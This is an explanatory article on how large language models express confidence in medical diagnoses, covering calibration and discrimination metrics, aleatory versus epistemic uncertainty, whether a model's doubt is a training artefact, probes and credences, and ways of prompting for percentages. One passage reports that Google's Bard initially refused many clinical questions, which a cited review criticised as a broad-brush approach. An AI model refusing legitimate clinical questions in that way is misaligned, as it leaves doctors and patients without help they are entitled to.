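# Expressing confidence in diagnoses from large language models

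## Why a diagnosis from a language model needs a statement of confidence

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer requests. Given a description of a patient, an LLM will name a likely disease. People with symptoms now use LLMs for this, and researchers test them against doctors. The stated confidence of an answer is the certainty expressed in the model's output, either as a percentage ("80% sure") or in words ("probably"). Researchers study whether these statements match how often the answers are right, and whether readers can use them to decide when to check a diagnosis against another source.

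In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that started two hours ago and gets worse when he breathes in. The doctor is considering three diagnoses: a heart attack, a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), and a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery out of the heart. She types the findings into an LLM and gets back pulmonary embolism as the most likely diagnosis.

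Suppose that answers of this kind from this model are right 95% of the time. Then she can reasonably start a blood thinner while the patient waits for the scan that will confirm the clot, because delay is dangerous and the drug is probably the right one. Now suppose they are right 60% of the time. Four answers in ten are wrong, and some of the patients behind those wrong answers have a torn aorta, where a blood thinner can make the bleeding fatal. So she holds the drug back, orders a scan that shows the aorta as well as the lungs, repeats the blood test for heart damage and phones a cardiologist. The patient and the reply are the same, and the sensible next hour is quite different. (Even a 5% error rate may be too high if most of the errors are torn aortas. Any rule for consulting someone else has to take the harm of each mistake into account.)

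### How a language model arrives at a diagnosis

The software first cuts the doctor's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the end and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

Those probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the network predicts real text well. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, gives an example in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026). In the medical literature, the word "pneumonia" reliably follows certain findings, such as fever with a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, so a network that predicts this literature well will produce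 the word after a description of those findings. Parsons compares this to an experienced doctor matching a patient against a remembered picture of a disease.

A raw text predictor makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. *Large language models in medicine* (Thirunavukarasu, Ting and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. Researchers wrote example requests and replies for the model to learn from. Human graders then ranked the model's own replies, and a second network learned from those rankings to grade more replies than people could.

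This procedure does not guarantee that the wording becomes more tentative when the model's diagnosis is less reliable. Suppose that, at the point where the reply has to name the disease, the network gives "pulmonary" a probability of 0.95, or 0.60 with the rest spread over the other two diagnoses. In either case, the software will usually pick "pulmonary", "embolism" will follow, and the sentence will end in the same assured textbook style. The doctor sees the words but not the probability. Many current models also write out long working before they answer, and this working has often settled which word comes next, so even the internal probability is no simple measure of being right. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues write that training can produce plausible and coherent replies that are not necessarily accurate.

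A model produces phrases such as "possibly" or "I am about 60% sure" by the same prediction process as the diagnosis itself. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the diagnoses it states with more confidence are more often correct.

### How accurate the models are now

A doctor might rely on the model's track record instead of a statement of confidence, and that record is now very good. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis among its suggestions in 78.3% of them. The team also compared a later version, o1, with two senior doctors on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two other doctors graded the suggestions without knowing which came from a machine. At triage,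 when least is known about a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. By the time of admission to a ward, the gap had narrowed to 81.6% against 78.9% and 69.7%.

Those models are old now. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that runs an LLM as a simulated panel of doctors. Most medical AI takes in all the findings at once, but this system chooses its questions and tests and revises its working diagnosis as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set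 of more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and not from the panel arrangement. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because Microsoft tested individual generalists, while in practice specialists or whole teams handle cases this strange. The patients were also simulated, so the scores do not yet show whether the system affects anyone's health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

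Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes people increasingly asking chatbots about their health, and warns that they may end up no closer to the answer even when the chatbot could have supplied it. Something similar happens to doctors. Brodeur and colleagues cite median scores from an earlier experiment on six diagnostic cases never released publicly: 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors who could consult GPT-4, and 74% for doctors with conventional resources. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that far outscored them. Six cases is a small set, and the result has several possible explanations, but an obvious one is that the doctors could not tell when to accept GPT-4's answers.

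A track record does not help with that, because it gives the same figure for every patient. An accuracy of 83% on 304 cases leaves about fifty wrong answers without showing which ones they are. Better models probably also make the wrong answers harder for the reader to spot. Doctors who solve 36% of such cases using reference books are not well placed to find the model's mistakes on their own.

### Two probabilities that look alike

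"How sure are you?" can refer to either of two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. One is the probability that this patient has a given disease. The other is the probability that the model's answer is correct, or answer confidence for short.

When the answer is a single disease name, the disease probability and the answer confidence are the same, because "pulmonary embolism" is correct exactly when the patient has one. They can differ when the answer takes another form. Suppose a patient has a cough, a fever and a faint crackle in one lung, and a model answers that there is a 20% chance of pneumonia. That answer is correct if about 20 in every 100 patients with these findings have pneumonia. The disease probability is then 20%, but the answer confidence might be 95%, say because several large studies agree on the figure. A reader who mistakes the 20% for the model's confidence in its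 answer will ignore good advice, and one who mistakes the 95% for the chance of pneumonia will treat a patient who probably doesn't have it.

Doctors work with disease probabilities all the time. The pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has the disease before a given test result is known, and the result raises or lowers it. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of patients without it. Of 100 patients like the one above, 20 have pneumonia, and 16 of them show a shadow. Another 8 show a shadow among the 80 who don't have pneumonia. So 16 of the 24 patients with a shadow have pneumonia, which means a shadow raises the probability from 20% to 67%.

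Brodeur and colleagues tested how well models estimate disease probabilities separately from how well they name diseases. They used five primary-care cases that 553 clinicians had worked through in an earlier study. For each case, they compared the clinicians' and models' estimates, before and after a diagnostic test, with reference values that an expert panel had drawn from the literature. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview, and o1-preview did modestly better than GPT-4 overall. This is decent evidence, though from only five cases, that models can estimate disease probabilities. It doesn't show whether a model's answer confidence can distinguish its good estimates from its bad ones.

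Answer confidence also depends on what counts as correct. On the 143 journal cases, o1-preview's first suggestion was right 52% of the time. Its whole list contained the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time. If graders also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure was 97.9%. A flat "80% sure" attached to every reply would be about right for the list, far too high for the first name on it, and too low by the loosest standard. So a percentage means little until someone has specified what it is a percentage of. (Whether the remaining doubt lies in the patient or in the model's training is a further matter.)

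### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The chest-pain doctor needs calibration to know whether a diagnosis has a 95% or a 60% chance of being right, and discrimination to know which of today's twenty answers to check first.

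The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence pᵢ, written as a fraction, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

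Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better again, and both calibration and discrimination affect the result.

Researchers measure discrimination alone with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

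If a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and seven are right, all ten fall in one bin with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.20. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25, the same as for stating 50% every time. The AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence, which makes all comparisons ties.

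Ten answers are very few, though. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence would still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of such batches, so showing that a model is overconfident requires many more cases.

In the next table, the seven right and three wrong answers stay the same and only the stated confidence changes. For the ECE in the last row, 99% and 90% fall in separate bins.

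| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the seven right, 90% for the three wrong | 0.277 | 0.243 | 1 |

The scores in the middle row are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check. The last row has perfect discrimination, although its calibration is the worst of the three. Taking its scores at face value is dangerous, because every answer stated at 90% is wrong. But a hospital with enough past cases could notice the pattern and relabel the scale so that any score under 95% means the answer should be checked. Relabelling repairs calibration easily, but it can't show which answers are wrong in the first two rows, where every answer has the same score. Poor discrimination is therefore a more serious defect than poor calibration for a doctor deciding when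 to look elsewhere.

### The call for uncertainty indicators

Thirunavukarasu and colleagues proposed such a score for medical LLMs in their 2023 review in *Nature Medicine*. They complained that chatbots did not show how far to trust a given output, and suggested "uncertainty indicators" as one remedy for inaccuracy. A model with these indicators could work semi-autonomously, as long as a responsible clinician was brought in wherever it could not provide useful information. By contrast, Google's Bard chatbot initially refused many clinical questions altogether, which they criticised as a broad-brush approach that held back useful tools.

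The review framed this as a measure for the period before models match or exceed human experts. Models have now done so on several of the tests above, but handing cases over to a doctor can still improve results. It helps when the doctor, or a scan, does better than the model on the particular cases that the indicator picks out, which can happen even if the model is far ahead overall. The model's higher average accuracy does weaken the case for handing over, since doing so might make the results worse. The indicator therefore has to track answer confidence and discriminate well. A reported 20% chance of pneumonia, even if accurate, is not enough for the doctor to decide whether to step in.

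## Whether the model's uncertainty is about the patient or comes from its training

Suppose an LLM gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 60% for the man with chest pain. The model's uncertainty could have different causes. The findings so far may fit a heart attack or a torn aorta almost as well, in which case anyone working from the same notes should also be uncertain. The model may have learned from too few cases like his. Or 60% may be how often "pulmonary embolism" follows similar text in the training documents, in which case the doctor learns little about him from the figure.

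She would like to know where the model's uncertainty comes from, because the remedies differ. A scan adds findings about the patient, and a cardiologist may have seen cases that were missing from the model's training. If the model's stated confidence reflects the habits of medical writers, neither will correct it, and she would need a record of how often diagnoses given with that confidence were correct in real patients.

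### Chance in the case and gaps in knowledge

Aleatory uncertainty (“aleatoric” in many papers) comes from chance or noise in the case itself, so a better model of the same data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more evidence or learning could reduce it.

*The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) gives the spread of cancer as an example of chance. Two patients can have the same tumour and the same operation, yet only one relapses because a few stray cells happened to settle somewhere. In diagnosis, the noise often comes from the test. In *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, Popat and Ive (2023) trained networks to detect dementia and depression from text. They attribute aleatory uncertainty to unreliable tests,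 doctors' mistakes and facts that the doctor used but the record omits, and epistemic uncertainty to a shortage of similar cases. For example, if an inherited disease appears in only three case reports in the training corpus, a specialist might recognise it at once from findings that leave the model with very little to go on.

Popat and Ive point out that a more reliable test can still reduce aleatory uncertainty, because it changes the data. So a scan can settle the doubt about the man's chest pain even if no improvement to the LLM could settle it from the triage notes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) similarly note, in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, that someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the standard example of chance. They conclude that the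 distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty holds only within a chosen model of the situation.

### Splitting the total

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the options:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one disease has all the probability and 1 bit when two diseases have half each. The decomposition is then

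H[P(y | x)] = E_θ[ H[P(y | x, θ)] ] + I(y ; θ | x)

Here x stands for the patient's findings, y for the disease and θ for one setting of the network's parameters. Many settings fit the training data about equally well, and P(y | x) is the average of their predictions. The expected entropy, E_θ[…], is the uncertainty in each setting's prediction, averaged over the settings, which researchers interpret as aleatory uncertainty. The mutual information, I, measures how much the predictions differ between settings, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

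In the next table, two networks assign probabilities to an embolism and a heart attack. Their average prediction is 50% for each diagnosis in every row, so the total uncertainty never changes.

| Probability of embolism from the two networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatory) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
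| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Someone who saw only the averaged 50% could not tell these rows apart. To get more than one prediction per patient, Popat and Ive trained the same network from different random starting points, or switched off random parts of one network at each run. A new starting point alone can reverse a patient's diagnosis. Training a large LLM several times is too expensive for most groups, so researchers sometimes use a few different LLMs instead.

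### The argument that the doubt is an artefact

Artefactual uncertainty is apparent doubt or confidence that comes from the model's training text and fitted parameters rather than from an assessment of the patient. Arguably, all of an LLM's uncertainty is artefactual.

Training on a huge corpus pushes a language model's token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, as Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. So the probability of "embolism" after a description of chest pain estimates how often writers put "embolism" after such descriptions. Some evidence suggests this holds in practice. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that output probabilities on factual questions correlate with how often the relevant facts occur together in text.

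The training process can also change a model's stated confidence in a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the patient. The same corpus can produce different parameters depending on the random starting point, the size of the network and when the developer stopped training. Later training on people's preferences can make the model overconfident.

The model learns to hedge from its training text. Writers hedge out of politeness and professional habit as well as doubt, so the model learns all three kinds of hedging together.

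Finally, the training algorithm compares each prediction with the next word in a text, not with a patient's scan or post-mortem. According to this argument, the model's apparent doubt is therefore a by-product of text and parameters, and a doctor is mistaken to read it as a judgement about her patient.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) made a similar but much more cautious claim in *Navigating the Grey Area*, a study of general-knowledge questions. They wrote that their findings "may suggest" that models' behaviour rests on "mimicking observed language use, rather than truly reflecting epistemic uncertainty".

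The premises are mostly true, but they are all about where the number comes from, while the conclusion is about what a doctor can learn from it. The doctor's own doubt also comes from books and past cases, none of which involved this patient. The model does receive the man's findings before it answers, so different findings would produce different probabilities. The conclusion follows only if frequencies in medical text differ from frequencies among patients.

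### A disease that is commoner in print than in the clinic

An invented example shows how this could happen. Attacks of headache, sweating and a pounding heart are the textbook signs of phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland. Suppose the training corpus contains 1,000 short case descriptions with these findings, and the answer is phaeochromocytoma in 600 of them because exam writers and journal editors favour it, but only 100 of every 1,000 clinic patients with the same findings have the tumour.

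A network that fits this corpus perfectly gives phaeochromocytoma a probability of 60%. This is perfectly calibrated for exam questions of the same kind, where the diagnosis is right 60% of the time, but in the clinic the network gives the same probability and is right only 10% of the time.

The entropy decomposition doesn't detect this error. If ten networks learn from the same vignettes and all give 60%, the mutual information is zero and the decomposition counts all 0.97 bits as aleatory. At the actual rate of 10% among the clinic's patients, the aleatory uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because it only fixes the networks more firmly at 60%. The error therefore comes from neither chance in the patient nor a shortage of data in the usual sense, which is probably the best reason to have a separate word for it.

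How closely real LLMs resemble the example is an empirical question. Medical text also contains prevalence tables and many statements that phaeochromocytoma is rare, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use these. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview estimated disease probabilities fairly well on five primary-care cases, which would be surprising if the model only counted vignettes. However, *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) reports limitations in three methods of getting pre-test probabilities from two older models.

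### The evidence that models copy hedges

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested language models that are now several generations old. They asked trivia questions and started the model's answer with one of fifty phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Answers were right less often after confident phrases. Averaged over four sets of questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 47% right after phrases of doubt and 40% after phrases of certainty. On one set, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

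To find an explanation, the team searched the Pile, a public collection of training text. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often soften it to be polite. A model that has learned this pattern may well continue a confident opening as a confused questioner would.

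Percentages did no better. When its answer opened with "I'm 90% sure it's", the model was right 57% of the time on one set of questions, and accuracy tended to drop when the opening said 100% instead. Of the 100 uses of "100%" that the team read in the corpus, 44 came with a negation, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

This is good evidence that the models had absorbed the social habits that go with hedging, but weaker evidence about a model's own doubt, because the researchers supplied the phrases and the model only completed them. When models produced their own phrases in preliminary trials, the researchers found them hard to calibrate, though expressions of doubt were slightly better than expressions of certainty.

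The effect was also smaller in the newer models. On the same 200 questions, hedged openings beat emphatic ones by 7.6 percentage points in the main GPT-3 model, by 5.3 points in a version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and by 2.9 points in GPT-4. These numbers may not hold for a model from late 2026.

The worry about mimicry remains, though. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, warn that when a chatbot lists competing possibilities, it may be reproducing a list common in similar training examples rather than reflecting its own internal state. They point to new metrics, such as SelfReflect, as a way to check.

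### How much of the dispute is about words

Someone in machine learning might answer that the artefact thesis is only about epistemic uncertainty under a new name. In that field, the term usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters. Popat and Ive define it as doubt over which parameters or functions best explain the observed data, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the focus on a model's weights the conventional view. By this definition, doubt that arises from fitting the parameters is epistemic, and a third category is unnecessary.

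*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* shows how close the two descriptions can be. It discusses heatmaps that use confidence scores to mark the parts of a medical image that need a doctor's attention. The heatmaps often reflect limits in the training data or the network's design, so clinicians mistake the model's gaps for real medical complexity. This is nearly the complaint in the artefact thesis, but the paper calls the uncertainty "epistemic".

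Agreeing on definitions resolves some of the disagreement, but the disagreement over the phaeochromocytoma example remains. The ten networks agree there, so there is no uncertainty about the parameters, yet the answer is still off by fifty percentage points. One could call the error epistemic in a broader sense, since records of what clinic patients turned out to have would correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues favour something like this. They would count as epistemic any uncertainty that an experiment can reduce, and the experiment might be a clarifying question or a change to the prompt. This broader definition is sensible, but with it the doctor can no longer tell from the word "epistemic" what to do until someone names the experiment.

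Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought, some of which directly contradict each other. Suppose training has ruled out every model of some set of findings except two, one in which all patients with those findings have the disease and one in which none do. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum, as in the bottom row of the table above. If it means the number of remaining models, it is close to its minimum. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar patients the data contained.

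Researchers also disagree about what counts as "aleatory". When the data follow a curve and the model can only draw straight lines, even the best line makes errors. Some researchers call these errors aleatory because no amount of data would improve the line. Others say the errors can't be aleatory because a curve would do better.

Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are harder to tell apart in conversation, because a chatbot can ask questions. With the triage notes alone, the doubt about the man's chest pain looks irreducible, but the LLM can reduce it by asking whether he has just come off a long flight. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that one earlier study labels the doubt from unclear questions aleatoric, meaning irreducible, and then proposes to reduce it by asking the user.

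Even with a fixed definition, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure separately. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts) cites experiments in which the aleatory and epistemic estimates ranked cases in almost the same order for all twelve methods tested, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The example it plots is an image classifier, so LLMs may differ. If the result carries over to diagnosis, a hospital can't use one estimate to choose patients for a scan and the other to choose patients for a specialist. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep "aleatory" and "epistemic" as rough labels, as long as whoever uses them explains what they mean.

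### What probes find inside the network

A more substantive reply to the artefact thesis uses the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes in predicting the next word. A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used probes to separate uncertainty due to a missing fact from uncertainty due to the ordinary variety of language. "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of" has one right continuation, so uncertainty about the next word suggests a missing fact. "Sweden has beautiful" has many, so a low probability on "lakes" doesn't make it doubtful that Sweden has beautiful lakes.

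The team ran a small model and a much larger one over the same text. Where the small model was unsure of the next word and the large one was almost certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, since a better model had removed it. They trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's hidden states alone. To keep the probes from relying on shortcuts, they trained each one only on words where the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, and they balanced the labels for each preceding word.

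The probes were almost perfect on Wikipedia articles, most of them too recent to be in the models' training data. They also worked surprisingly well on computer code, foreign-language text and forum posts without further training. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks may encode epistemic uncertainty natively, but said they didn't know how.

Another version of the method works without the large model. It puts a candidate answer into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, assuming that a model copies more when it lacks a fact. This version reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.55 for plain entropy, but the method failed on another family of models that repeated whatever they saw.

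These results count against the simplest version of the artefact thesis, that an LLM's doubt reflects only word counts. The network's internal state does differ between cases where it lacks knowledge and cases where a sentence could continue in many ways. But the probes learned to predict a larger model's certainty about text. In the phaeochromocytoma example, a larger model trained on the same vignettes would also give 60%, so the probe would learn to treat the case as one that nobody could settle. A clinical probe would need labels based on patients' eventual diagnoses. The team also says that its classifiers still miss too many cases on realistic data for practical use.

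### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues found a harder limit. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The cross-entropy on the left is the total uncertainty. The aleatory part is H(p*), the spread in the true answers. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σᵢ p*ᵢ log₂(p*ᵢ / pᵢ), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

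When a question has a single right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely assigns little to any one answer, including the right one, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy usually goes with low epistemic uncertainty if the model performs well on average.

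The guarantee disappears when there are several valid answers. Suppose a model gives 50% each to viral and bacterial pneumonia. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if patients with these findings split evenly between the two, but 1 bit if they all have viral pneumonia. The model's output is the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that every possible prediction is perfect under one true distribution and badly wrong under another, so no formula that uses only the model's own distribution can distinguish the two cases.

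Their experiments support this. They used open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and about 3,000 questions, many of which had several right answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They estimated p* from how often Wikipedia links each answer to the question's subject. They scored each measure by how often it correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. For Google's Gemma 3, the entropy of the model's answers scored 0.91 on ordinary trivia, but 0.55 and 0.66 on the two sets with ambiguous questions. The score for disagreement among three different LLMs fell from 0.85 to 0.51 and 0.58. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures ranked questions backwards.

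Probe performance also fell, from 0.73 to 0.59 and 0.62 for the better of the two designs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ahdritz and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Their probes had to detect whether a larger model would be nearly certain of the next word, while Tomov and colleagues' probes had to estimate how far the model's whole distribution was from the truth when several answers were valid. A network could easily encode enough information for the first task but not the second.

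If Wikipedia counts are taken as the truth, the network that gives phaeochromocytoma 60% has no epistemic uncertainty, because it matches its corpus exactly, but it has 0.79 bits if clinic patients are taken as the truth instead. Tomov and colleagues checked their counts against other collections of text. That is reasonable for trivia, but in medicine the dispute is over whether text can stand in for patients.

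The problem applies to diagnosis too. The man either has an embolism or does not, but patients with identical triage notes can have different diseases, so the true distribution for those notes is also spread out. The fit is imperfect, because Tomov and colleagues had in mind ambiguity that no clarification can remove, and a scan often removes the doctor's. If she only wants to know whether "pulmonary embolism" is right, she can ignore whether the uncertainty is about the patient or comes from the model's training, because a model that correctly gives two diseases equal probability will still be wrong half the time. She needs the distinction when the answer is itself a probability, such as the 20% chance of pneumonia mentioned earlier, and she wants to know whether that probability is sound. The proof implies that she can't work this out from the 20% itself and needs other evidence.

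### Whether there is any confidence to measure

The origin of an LLM's percentage may not matter. The mercury in a thermometer rises simply because it expands as it warms, and doctors rely on it because the reading tracks the fever. Similarly, if an LLM's percentages are well calibrated in a doctor's hospital, she can use them, whatever produced them.

This is a strong reply, and it may be enough for clinical purposes, but the comparison makes the LLM seem more reliable than it is. Mercury expands in the same way in every patient, whereas the 60% for phaeochromocytoma was accurate on exam questions and badly wrong in the clinic. A hospital would have to check calibration on its own patients, and again whenever the patients or the model changed.

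Keeling and Street ask whether researchers who write that a model is "80% confident" mean it literally, as a claim that the model has a credence, the philosopher's term for a degree of belief. They argue that researchers generally do. The phrase can't be shorthand for token probabilities, they argue, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world and not only in which word comes next. They also argue that it means more than a useful, well-calibrated number, because several teams say they want honest models and distinguish these from models that merely imitate a well-calibrated person. That is a fair reading of those teams, but a hospital doesn't have to share their aims.

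Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that LLMs have credences, or degrees of belief. They set aside a model's own reports of its confidence, because a model trained to imitate human language could produce those reports without having credences. This is a stricter form of the argument that a model's hedges are an artefact of its training. Credences might explain why models can navigate a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes of a model's hidden states can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so those states contain information about truth, though not necessarily as a degree of belief.

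They are more sceptical about the tests. If a researcher asks the model for a percentage, software draws the reply at random from several possible ones, so a single reply may miss. Asking many times helps, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user controls. One of them is the temperature T, which enters when the software turns the network's raw scores xₖ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

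If embolism and heart attack are the only options and embolism scores one point higher, the same model gives embolism 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full range of words. Even then, they see no explanation for why the frequency of an answer across repeated samples should match a credence.

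Token probabilities are also hard to interpret as credences, because they are assigned to words rather than claims. If a model is asked whether a patient has an embolism, the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" could be added together, since all three affirm it. But "probably" should count too, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "yes" with 12% on "probably". Two wordings of the same question can also give different probabilities.

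Sensitivity to wording is a more serious objection than variation from one occasion to the next. People's reports of their own confidence also vary between occasions, as Keeling and Street allow, and a noisy reading can still be useful on average. But a doctor who rephrases her question may get a different number for the same patient, which is a problem even for someone who only wants the number as a measurement.

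### What each view predicts

Researchers could test the artefact thesis by training two small models on the same medical text, except that phaeochromocytoma is the answer in 60% of one model's vignettes and 10% of the other's. If the thesis is right, the two models' confidence in that diagnosis for real clinic patients will differ by roughly that much, even if both corpora state how rare the tumour is. An easier test uses a model that has already been trained. Researchers could write up one patient's notes as a journal case report and then as a routine clinic letter, with the same findings in both, and check whether the model's confidence changes.

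If a model's doubt reflects the evidence about the patient, a change in the case's writing style should barely affect it, while a decisive scan result should change it a lot, by roughly as much as the result warrants. A probe trained on final diagnoses at one hospital should also detect the model's errors at another.

On the thermometer view, a doctor can use the model's confidence without considering where the number came from. This view predicts that calibration measured at one hospital will hold at another with similar patients, though it predicts nothing about the inside of the network. If the calibration doesn't hold at the second hospital, the doctor no longer has a reason to ignore how the number was produced.

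If LLMs have credences, different ways of measuring them should give similar results. At standard settings, the percentage a model states for a diagnosis, the share of its repeated answers that give that diagnosis, and the diagnosis's token probability should roughly agree, and they should still agree when someone rephrases the question. Altering the relevant hidden state should shift all three together and change which tests the model recommends.

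Tomov and colleagues' result could be tested on hospital records by grouping past patients with the same triage findings and treating each group's eventual diagnoses as the true distribution. The usual measures should rank the model's epistemic uncertainty well across groups where nearly everyone had the same disease, but hardly better than chance across groups with a mix of diseases. If Kirchhof and colleagues are right that estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mostly duplicate each other, a hospital that uses both to decide which patients with uncertain diagnoses get a scan and which see a specialist should do no better than one that uses total uncertainty alone.

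## Asking the model for a percentage

The simplest way to get an LLM's confidence in a diagnosis is to ask for a percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds a few words to the prompt, and the doctor doesn't need access to the network's internal probabilities. However, different ways of asking can give different numbers for the same patient.

### Four ways to ask

The shortest request is for one number after the answer. For the man with chest pain, it might read: "Name the most likely diagnosis. Then give the chance that you are right, from 0 to 100." *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a similar request and an explanation of the scale: 100 for certainty, 50 for a coin flip and 25 for a blind guess among four options. For a real patient, the number can reasonably fall well below 25, because a blind guess among all diseases would almost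 never be right.

A doctor with several diagnoses in mind can ask for a probability for each: "List the four most likely diagnoses and add 'something else' as a fifth entry. Divide 100% among the five." Each number is then a disease probability, and the highest is also the answer confidence of the first choice. The numbers don't always add up to 100%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for the probability of every option in multiple-choice tests and, when the total was off, divided each number by it, so that 60%, 40% and 20% would become 50%, 33% and 17%.

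The "something else" entry is there because the list may be poor. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The models, which included GPT-5, named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of candidates more than 80% of the time. If the man has a torn aorta and the list omits it, the probabilities can add up to 100% with none assigned to his disease.

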